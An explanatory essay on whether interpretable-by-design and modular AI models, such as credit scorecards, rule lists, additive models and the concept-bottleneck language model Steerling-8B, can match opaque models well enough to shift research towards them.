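# Whether interpretable-by-design and modular AI models can compete well enough to tip research towards them

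## What interpretable-by-design and modular models are, and what tipping research means

Interpretable-by-design models are AI models whose own workings people can read, in full or in some stated part. Modular models overlap with them. Their builders divide a network or a larger system into parts that someone can inspect, retrain or remove separately. Most well-known AI products are neither. Their developers train one very large network on a lot of data and try to understand it afterwards, with partial success. If readable designs can do the same work, or enough of it, a limited period of extra funding or favourable rules might tip research towards them, meaning that the rest of the field would switch permanently. People who build such models disagree about whether the models can do enough of that work.

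### A scorecard and a language model

Lenders have long worked with a kind of model that anyone can read. A credit scorecard lists facts about an applicant and gives points for each; *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) takes it as the industry standard. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, a paper on making such scorecards automatically from data, printed one for loan default that is only five lines long. This is the entire model:

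| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: value missing | −4 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0, or value missing | 2 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts | 2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or lower | 3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or lower | 3 |

A clerk adds the points and looks up the total in a second table, where 0 corresponds to a 13.2% risk of default, 3 to 32.0%, 6 to 59.3% and the maximum of 10 to 86.8%. The data come from real applications for home-equity credit, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) defines default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments at least once in the first 24 months.

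For an applicant with an external risk estimate of 75, twenty satisfactory accounts and a last inquiry four months ago, only the bottom line of the table applies, so the total is 3 and the risk is 32.0%. If the estimate were 68, the total would be 6 and the risk 59.3%, and the applicant could see which line made the difference. However, the external risk estimate supplies up to six of the ten points, and it is calculated elsewhere. The table shows how the estimate affects the score, but not how the estimate was produced.

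A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. The strengths of the connections between neurons are numbers called weights, and during training an algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. Most leading models arrange their neurons as a transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point, such as the earlier words that show what a pronoun refers to. Nobody writes the weights by hand or labels them. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of such a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He also points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps these models from making them, however well they might do it.

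### Black boxes, explanations and readable designs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both models that are too complicated for anyone to follow and models that their owners keep secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could follow if the company published it. Publishing a language model's weights, as some developers already do, does not let people follow how the model works.

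One response is to leave the black box as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output after training. Often this method is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box closely enough to support statements such as "people who are behind on existing credit are more likely to default". Rudin objects that the imitation can reach the same answers in a different way. Newer methods examine the network's internals as well as its answers, but many still rely on an approximation of those internals.

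The alternative is to make the model interpretable by design, so that people can read the components that compute the answer. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, offers a usable test that the readable components must be part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The scorecard passes because changing a 3 to a 1 lowers some applicants' risk. A post-hoc explanation fails because someone could rewrite it entirely without changing the model's answers. Passing is a matter of degree, since a design can include one readable layer in the computation and leave everything before it opaque.

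### Three levels at which builders can put understandability

The whole model can be simple, as with scorecards, short lists of if-then rules, and additive models, which compute a separate contribution from each input and sum them. These models suit tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful fields, like a loan application or a patient record. They suit text badly, because a single word in a document has no fixed meaning that a scorecard could assign points to.

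For text, builders mostly still use a neural network but constrain it or divide it into parts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), a post from the start-up Guide Labs, describes a concept bottleneck, a layer near the end of a transformer that forces each prediction to pass through a set of concepts. People named some of these concepts in advance ("legal", "apology"), and the network forms many others itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes transformers trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes it easier to isolate a circuit, the small set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour.

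Another way to divide a model is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input through a few of many sub-networks. Developers usually adopt it for efficiency, so an ordinary mixture of experts is modular without being especially readable, and its experts need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise. People often call these networks sparse because only some experts run at a time, but almost all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so they are dense in the OpenAI group's usage.

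The third way to make AI understandable is to build a system of separate parts, so that the understandability lies outside any single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. A lender could build a system in which a language model extracts figures from the applicant's documents, a scorecard uses them to estimate the risk, a fixed rule checks the legal limits and another language model drafts the letter. An auditor could read everything that passes between the parts and replace a faulty one. The two language models would still be opaque inside. How much that matters depends on how much of the work happens within the parts and how much in the exchanges between them.

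### Compute, loss and the price of tidy neurons

To compare a readable network with an opaque one, researchers need a common measure of performance and a common measure of the resources used. The second is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the network. Ismail and colleagues use a standard approximation: six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

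The usual performance measure is pretraining loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3, so lower is better. The effective-compute penalty is how many times as much training compute a readable model needs as an opaque one to reach the same performance. A readable model that needs three times the compute of a standard one to reach the same loss has a penalty of 3.

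Pretraining loss is a convenient but incomplete measure for comparing models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while the model is in use. Two models with equal pretraining loss could therefore still perform differently once they are finished.

One reason to expect interpretable models to perform worse is superposition, in which a network packs more concepts than it has neurons into overlapping patterns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a network five features to store (a feature is a property of the input, like the colour red) but only two dimensions to store them in. When all five features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each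 was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. But rare features seldom occur together, so the network can mostly filter out the noise.

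Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. But the picture fits what people see in large ones. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic looked inside its language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

Superposition makes neurons hard to read, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that it also lets a model represent more concepts with limited compute. A network that has to keep its concepts apart loses this advantage. The loss hardly matters for a scorecard, which has only five lines. It should be small for a model with a single concept layer, because the transformer underneath can still use superposition, and largest for a network whose every connection people are supposed to follow. A small performance penalty for one design is therefore poor evidence of a small penalty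 for another, and any figure needs a note of how much of the model was made readable.

### Three senses of "competitive"

Claims that readable models are competitive conflate at least three things. The strongest is that they perform equally well at equal cost. A weaker claim is that they perform equally well at a higher cost. The Guide Labs post contains both. It opens with a model of 8 billion weights "without sacrificing performance", but the company's measurements of its own models show a modest constant penalty at a fixed amount of compute, which the founders call a "fixed tax". Those measurements fit the weaker claim, though the extra cost may be small.

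In the remaining sense, a model competes if it is good enough for one market, such as mortgage lending. If lenders must explain their decisions, a readable model has to compete only with other readable models, not with the best opaque one. People who study how technologies spread would call this a protected niche, meaning a market where rules or special needs let a technology survive before it can compete in general. A readable model can do well in such a niche for decades, as scorecards have, without changing what anyone at a large AI company works on.

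### Tipping and path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of research to go where past research has already made progress. It works like people crossing a field to reach a bus stop. They walk where others have flattened the grass, and each crossing flattens it further. Another line across the field may be just as short, but nobody takes it because the grass there is long. If the farmer fences off the usual path for a month, people wade along the other line and wear it down. When the fence is removed, many of them keep to the new path because it is now as quick as the old one. Tipping is a lasting change like this in where people go, which continues after its cause has ended.

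Now suppose the other route runs through a bog. People put up with it while the fence stands and go back the same afternoon it comes down. The farmer could lay planks over the bog, and people might then stay, but only as long as he keeps replacing the planks. Or regular walkers might dig a drain, and then nobody would need planks.

Conventional deep learning is easier to pursue partly because so many researchers already use it. Rudin complained in 2018 that researchers were learning deep learning and not interpretable machine learning, and that the standard software offered little to anyone who wanted to build an interpretable model. A push towards interpretable models can reduce this kind of obstacle, because students, tools and known tricks accumulate with use. The effective-compute penalty may be harder to remove. Some of it may reflect inexperience and would shrink as people learned to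 train these models, but some may result from giving up superposition and would remain.

This is why tipping requires the remaining gap to close, or money to cover it until it does. Researchers choose between lines of work by comparing what each will yield, and a subsidy can make work on interpretable models the better choice even while those models lag. When the subsidy stops, researchers go back to comparing the models themselves. Whether anyone can afford to cover the gap until it closes depends on its size. For a developer with a compute bill of $300 million, a penalty of 1.05 adds $15 million, which a foundation or a government programme might cover for several years. A penalty of 10 adds $2.7 billion, and the same again for the next model. If the gap never closes, the research will always need a subsidy, which by definition means it has not tipped.

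The field analogy also makes tipping research look easier than it is. A fence stops everybody, but a subsidy for interpretable models leaves researchers free to keep working on opaque ones, so opaque models continue to improve while interpretable ones are being developed. Economists have formalised this kind of reasoning, notably for clean and dirty energy, where the same problem arises.

### Five positions

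- Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her collaborators hold that on tabular data interpretable models already match black boxes, so that there is usually no gap to pay for.
- The founders of Guide Labs, who have a product to sell, hold that builders can put interpretability into a language model at a small and constant cost, provided they design it in from the start.
- Researchers behind modular networks such as MoE-X, MONET and MxD, which Gao and colleagues cover in their survey, hope to get readable parts by dividing a network into simpler or much more numerous experts. Most such designs have so far had tests only at small or moderate scale.
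- The engineer Eric Drexler, the research organisation Ought and a group of researchers at NVIDIA favour, for differing reasons, systems assembled from narrower models and tools, in which people can check the steps between the parts.
- Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who built the weight-sparse networks, consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", that is, to equal the most capable models of the day, and see part of their value in helping to explain the dense networks that people already use.

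## The case that interpretable models already match black boxes on tabular data

Rudin argues that on tabular data, complicated classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones if the data is well prepared and each feature means something by itself, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. The complicated classifiers include deep neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", meaning that it is not a general law. She allows that some application may need a black box, but she had not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and lending.

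### Why people expect a trade-off

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, illustrated the trade-off in a 2016 call for proposals with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also thinks the field's habits exaggerate the differences between algorithms. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so authors tune their own method more than the competing methods and leave out datasets on which it does badly. Some studies compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with modern deep learning, which shows only that old algorithms are worse.

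Her best example of interpretability improving accuracy is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models at the end were sparse, with few terms. No team spent the same time on the same records with black boxes, so we can't tell from this example how large the advantage usually is.

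### What goes wrong with explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one person in ten gets an explanation for a decision the black box did not make, and nobody knows which people those are.

COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting re-arrest, shows how a model that imitates another can mislead by reaching the same answers in a different way. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. Her objection does not clear COMPAS of bias, but it means that the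 simple model could not show whether COMPAS used race, whereas the formula itself could have.

Opaque models also hide mistakes in their inputs. In her slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin counts 137 factors that someone enters by hand for each COMPAS survey. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. She cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

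Another of her examples is weaker. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed this, but she concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

### Rule lists and decision trees

CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, produces short lists of if-then rules. It produced this one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

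1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record and for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but not for a 40-year-old man with three prior offences. Anyone can see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object to it.

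CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to discard whole families of lists that cannot contain the best one. It finished on the Florida data in under a minute. The result can also be stable. According to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), a version limited to age and prior offences came out identical in all ten rounds of a test that left out a different tenth of the data each time.

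Rudin reports that the four lines above and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions on the Florida data. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that simple models match complicated ones, because COMPAS is secret and may be fairly simple too. She bases the broader claim on two earlier studies of recidivism, which found interpretable methods about as accurate as standard machine-learning ones.

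A decision tree is like a rule list that branches, with each answer leading to a different next question until a "leaf" gives the prediction. Older algorithms such as CART choose one question at a time and never revisit the choice, so they can end up with large trees that are no more accurate than a small one. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole.

### Scoring systems

The five-line loan scorecard is a scoring system. The obvious way to make one is to fit a logistic regression, an ordinary statistical model, and round its coefficients to whole-number points. Rudin says this tends to reduce accuracy, because the best whole-number model may not be a rounded version of the best unrestricted model.

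RiskSLIM, another algorithm from her group, searches directly for the best whole-number scores. Each feature can get from −10 to 10 points, and the algorithm again penalizes every feature with a nonzero score. With 23 features there are 21^23 possible scorecards, about 3 × 10^30, but RiskSLIM can usually find the best or nearly the best one in a few minutes if the number of features is moderate. Doctors have made such scores by hand for decades, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and dropping variables before he turned to the software.

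### Additive models, with one applicant scored by hand

A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves. If p is the probability of default, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here b is a starting value that everyone gets, x₁ to xₘ are the applicant's features, and each f is a curve that turns one feature into a contribution. The logarithm on the left converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so the contributions can be added together. Because the curves can bend, they can express patterns that a single coefficient in logistic regression cannot. For example, risk might fall steeply over the first year after a missed payment and hardly at all after the fifth.

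The following numbers are invented, but the features are of the kind that lenders use:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +0.1 |
| External risk estimate | 75 | −0.3 |
| Share of credit-card limit in use | 60% | +0.5 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 3 | +0.3 |
| Average age of accounts | 90 months | −0.2 |

The total is 0.4, and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 59.9%. The card balance adds the most to the total. If the applicant paid it down to 20% of the limit, and the curve gave −0.2 at that point, the total would be −0.3 and the probability 42.6%. A lender could give the applicant this exact explanation, and it would be the calculation the model uses.

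Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft distributes as open-source software, are additive models trained like boosted trees. The algorithm fits a very small tree to one feature, then another to the next, and cycles through the features many times in small steps. Because each tree uses only one feature, the trees for that feature add up to a single curve that people can plot. The algorithm then adds terms for a few pairs of features. If high card use and many inquiries together were worse than the sum of their separate effects, a pair term might add 0.2 to this applicant's total and raise the probability to 64.6%. People can read a pair term as a heat map, but a model with twenty curves and ten heat maps takes much longer to understand than a five-line scorecard.

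### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, released data on about 10,000 loan applicants and invited researchers to model their risk of default. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the paper by Rudin's team, describes the task as presenting an explainable model. Rudin remembers that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, and did not expect an accurate readable model to exist. Her team entered a readable model anyway. It sorts the 23 features into ten groups, scores each group with a small additive model and combines the ten scores with another.

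The usual measure besides accuracy is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rudin's slides put her team's model at 73.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.806, against 73% for the most accurate black box (boosted trees) and 0.80 for the one with the best AUC (a neural network). Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, published a fuller comparison over ten test sets:

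| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |

Most of the gaps are smaller than the spread between test sets, so the table supports "no worse" but not "better". Logistic regression, a decades-old method, comes second. Simpler models do almost as well. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* reports 73.6% for a single-layer version of the team's model, and Rudin and colleagues report about 72% for a seven-leaf tree that an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds.

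The same group built the winning model and tuned its rivals, a situation Rudin warns about in other people's papers. FICO gave the entry a Recognition Prize, but first prize went to an IBM model that uses six questions. The slides list 71.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.62 for the IBM model. That AUC is odd, since yes-or-no predictions that are right 71.8% of the time on a balanced dataset would already have an AUC of about 0.72, so it is safer not to rely on the comparison.

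The two-layer additive model matches boosted trees here without relying much on the external risk estimate, which is itself the output of someone else's model. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the estimate's values, the error of the boosted trees rose by 18%, but that of the additive model rose by only 1%. The additive model seems to get the same information from other features. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons. A readable model shows the real reasons for its predictions, but they need not be the causes of default.

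### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, all the models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of one crime. A model belongs to the set if its error is at most θ above that of the best model. If the best model errs on 27% of cases and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of 28% or less belongs to the set. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) made the argument precise, and it goes as follows.

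1. Many different models predict about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. Every complicated model in the set has a simple neighbour, meaning a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions. A shallow tree can often stand in for a deep one, for example.
3. Draw a ball around a good complicated model, just wide enough to reach its simple neighbour. If many such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least that many simple models.
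4. Everything in the set is accurate by definition, so these simple models are accurate too.

The more good models there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. For example, suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% of them are good, and 526 of them, drawn at random, are the simple ones. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, since simple models aren't actually chosen at random, but they think simple models may be spread among complicated ones in a roughly similar way.

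The argument depends mostly on the second step. A large Rashomon set can miss the simple models if they are all clustered in one part of the model space. Their theorem also requires the error to change smoothly as predictions change. They concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify for real methods and data.

They also ran experiments on 38 public datasets, nearly all small tables, sampling 250,000 decision trees per test round to estimate what fraction of all such trees were good. Wherever the fraction was relatively large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five percentage points of one another. That is a generous margin, wider than the gap between the best and worst models in the credit table above, and a lender would pay a lot for a five-point improvement. The algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the estimated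 fraction was small. This weakens a rule of thumb in the review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which suggests running several different algorithms and treating similar results as a sign that a simple model will do. The rule is still an easy way to decide whether to look for one.

### Noise as the reason

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many datasets have large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are partly random. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends on things that have not happened yet, such as whether they find a job.

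Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, and then chance flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that such noise always raises this variance, which loosens a bound on the gap between training and real performance. An analyst who checks a complicated model on fresh data will then see that it has partly memorised noise, and will choose a simpler kind of model. When they added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.

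They also show that good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complicated one, so a simple class is easier to search. They prove this for decision trees under assumptions they consider typical, including that some features are useless, and they observed it in 19 datasets. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests more on experiments than on theory.

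This result does not by itself establish Rudin's conclusion. Noise gives analysts a reason to simplify, but they can do so by penalising complexity within a black box. In the same experiments, the best number of boosted trees also fell as noise rose, and an analyst could stop there, with a smaller set of trees that nobody can read. The theory explains why great complexity is wasted on noisy data, but only direct comparisons can show whether simplifying further, to a readable model, loses accuracy. Those comparisons now include the benchmarks and pretrained tabular networks of 2025 and 2026.

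The theory explains when interpretable models should fail to match black boxes. Rudin and colleagues say that Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated rule determines the outcomes without noise. A black box is such a rule, since it always gives the same output for the same input. This is why a simple model trained to imitate a black box loses accuracy, even where one trained on the real outcomes would match the black box.

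### The effort, and a rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin accepts that readable models can be hard to make. Finding the best small model is computationally hard in the worst case, and an expert in the field has to decide what counts as readable. Many organisations have no analyst with the training. On clean, complete data a black box is much less work, and she defends the extra effort only where mistakes have serious consequences. She also uses "interpretable" broadly, to include models whose only constraint is that the output rises when a certain input rises, and says that her optimism depends on this broad definition. Her optimism therefore applies less to models whose whole calculation a person can follow.

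Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the company selling the black box. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under the strong rule, someone would have to decide what counts as equal performance when results vary by two points between test sets, and sellers would have little reason to search hard for a model that would get their product banned. The weaker version would at least make them run the comparison. By 2024 Rudin and colleagues wanted interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, except when a model is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason, or when building an interpretable model is impractical.

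She turned to regulation because equal accuracy had not tipped the market. The accuracy gap in predicting recidivism was already about zero, but she says this evidence did not slow the courts' move towards proprietary tools. A company can charge for every COMPAS prediction, but nobody can make money from a four-line model that anyone may copy. Of the obstacles she lists, profit is the only one she thinks can't be overcome without policy. She suggests paying the makers of readable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

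## The case that interpretability can be built into language models at a small cost

Rudin's readable models need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which the words of a document are not. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by computing meaningful inputs inside the network. It assigns each concept a strength and predicts from a simple sum of the strengths, much as the additive credit model adds up the effects of card balances and credit inquiries.

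Guide Labs makes the fullest case in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its technical report on the language model Steerling-8B. The company defends its founders' claim that the cost is small and constant, and argues that models also become easier to understand as they get larger. All the figures for Steerling come from Guide Labs, which built, trained and tested the model itself. It released the weights in February with a post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), so outsiders can check the test scores and how the layer works. Checking the cost is harder because it requires training many models again, with and without the layer.

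### Why build the concepts in during training

An ordinary language model is trained only to predict the next token, so nothing in its training encourages it to represent concepts in a way people can find. Researchers often search for concepts after training by using a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a concept in the network's internal numbers. Guide Labs objects that a probe might detect sarcasm perfectly in a network that never uses this information to choose a word. Another popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a trained network's internal state as a combination of many candidate features. The company cites research in which autoencoders with different random starting points produced different features, and in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests.

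When the concepts are part of the computation, changing one changes the output. The company requires the explanation to predict by how much, for the kinds of changes that occurred in training. Each concept's name must also be accurate, and the concepts together must account for a stated share of the prediction. The company claims only that people can get reliable answers to certain questions about an output, not that they can follow the whole network.

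### Concept bottlenecks before Steerling

Koh and colleagues described the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. A bird classifier of this kind might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then name the species from those estimates alone. Anyone can correct a wrong estimate and see how the answer changes. But the classifier can't use information that the list of concepts leaves out, so its accuracy often falls. Later designs recovered accuracy by adding a side channel that carries other information past the concepts, but the network may then rely mostly on the side channel.

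In 2025, concept-bottleneck LLMs (CB-LLMs) applied the side-channel design to language models. They use adversarial training, which sets one objective against another, to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel, so that the model has to use the concepts themselves. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues call the general drawback of this approach an "alignment tax": the constraint may limit what the network can express, or someone has to supply extra labels, as Guide Labs did in large numbers.

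### Labelling over a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts covered web pages, science and code in enough detail, so Guide Labs made one with Atlas, an automated four-step system.

1. The company sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long.
2. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion weights, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. This produced about 14 million different tags.
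3. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. The company discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone, demographic groups and safety-related content, the final list had 33,732 entries.
4. The company trained a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, to assign these labels, and ran it over 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

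The labelling probably added little compute. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on it, so the fourth step needed roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling.

The labels are rough. Mistral-Small, a language model, rated them on new text from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. The company counted a 2 as a success, although that score means the concept is only weakly present. The labelling model had been trained on Mistral-Small's own tags, which could have biased the ratings, but people who rated small samples at earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral-Small did.

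The company also showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and noise in 17%. In a blind second round on 34 of these concepts, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. On this small sample, the Atlas names were at least as good as the human-written ones. The company did not test whether Steerling uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

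### How the layer splits a score

At each position in the text, Steerling's transformer produces a final hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the output layer turns h directly into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Steerling puts a concept module between h and the output layer. One small network takes h and estimates the strength kᵢ, from 0 to 1, of each known concept. Another estimates the strength uⱼ of each of about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels.

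Every concept also has its own list of 4,096 numbers, Kᵢ for a known concept and Uⱼ for an unknown one. The module writes the hidden state as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where ε, the residual, is whatever the concepts leave over. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit for a token y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model is considering the word "diversify". With invented numbers, the sum might be:

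| Part of the hidden state | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: investing | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept: risk | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 1.1 |
| Residual | | | 0.3 |
| Logit for "diversify" | | | 3.8 |

If an engineer sets "risk" to zero and changes nothing else, the logit for "diversify" falls by 0.6 to 3.2. Its odds relative to any word that "risk" does not affect fall by about 45%, since e^−0.6 is 0.55.

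The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the other parts leave out. Anyone could write the hidden state of any language model as a few arbitrary lists of numbers plus a remainder, so the split is informative only if the remainder contributes little to the final scores. Guide Labs reports that known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of those scores. The transformer underneath the layer remains as opaque as before.

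### Training the model to use its concepts

The algebra guarantees little, so Steerling's interpretability depends mostly on training. The training objective adds three penalties to the usual one for bad predictions.

The concept penalty teaches the module to detect the labelled concepts. A label covers a whole chunk and does not show which words express the concept, so the company combines the strengths at each token into a probability that the concept appears somewhere:

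P(concept appears) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₜ)

If a chunk had three tokens with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.93. One token with a high strength is enough to match the label, so the model can learn on its own where in the chunk the concept belongs.

A reconstruction penalty trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave unexplained, which shrinks the residual. An independence penalty discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Without the independence penalty, the model could keep an unlabelled version of "finance" alongside the labelled one, and switching off the labelled one would change very little.

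The company also randomly drops parts of the residual during training so that the model cannot rely on it instead of the concepts. Another risk is leakage, where a concept encodes information that its name doesn't describe. A concept called "sports", for example, might also encode a person's gender. To reduce leakage, the company often replaces the model's concept estimates with the correct labels early in training, which leaves less room for extra information in the estimates. By the end of training, the model uses only its own estimates, and only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position.

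Steerling is a diffusion model, so it starts with blanks and fills them in, in any order, within blocks of 64 tokens. Most language models produce one token at a time from left to right. The concept module works with either kind. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because the model learns that a blank means there is no information at that position. Engineers can then estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. An ordinary model isn't trained on blanks, so its response to one is hard to interpret.

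The company offers a third kind of explanation, which retrieves training passages that resemble an output. The release post describes these passages as the data that "drove" the output, but the later technical report claims only that they are similar to it.

### Steering by a concept

Each concept has its own list of numbers in the model, so engineers can add that list to the hidden state to push the text towards the concept, or subtract it to push the text away. With other language models, they first have to estimate such a list from the trained network. But when Guide Labs subtracted the concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept slightly lowers their scores. The company now lowers the scores of only those tokens that the concept makes more likely.

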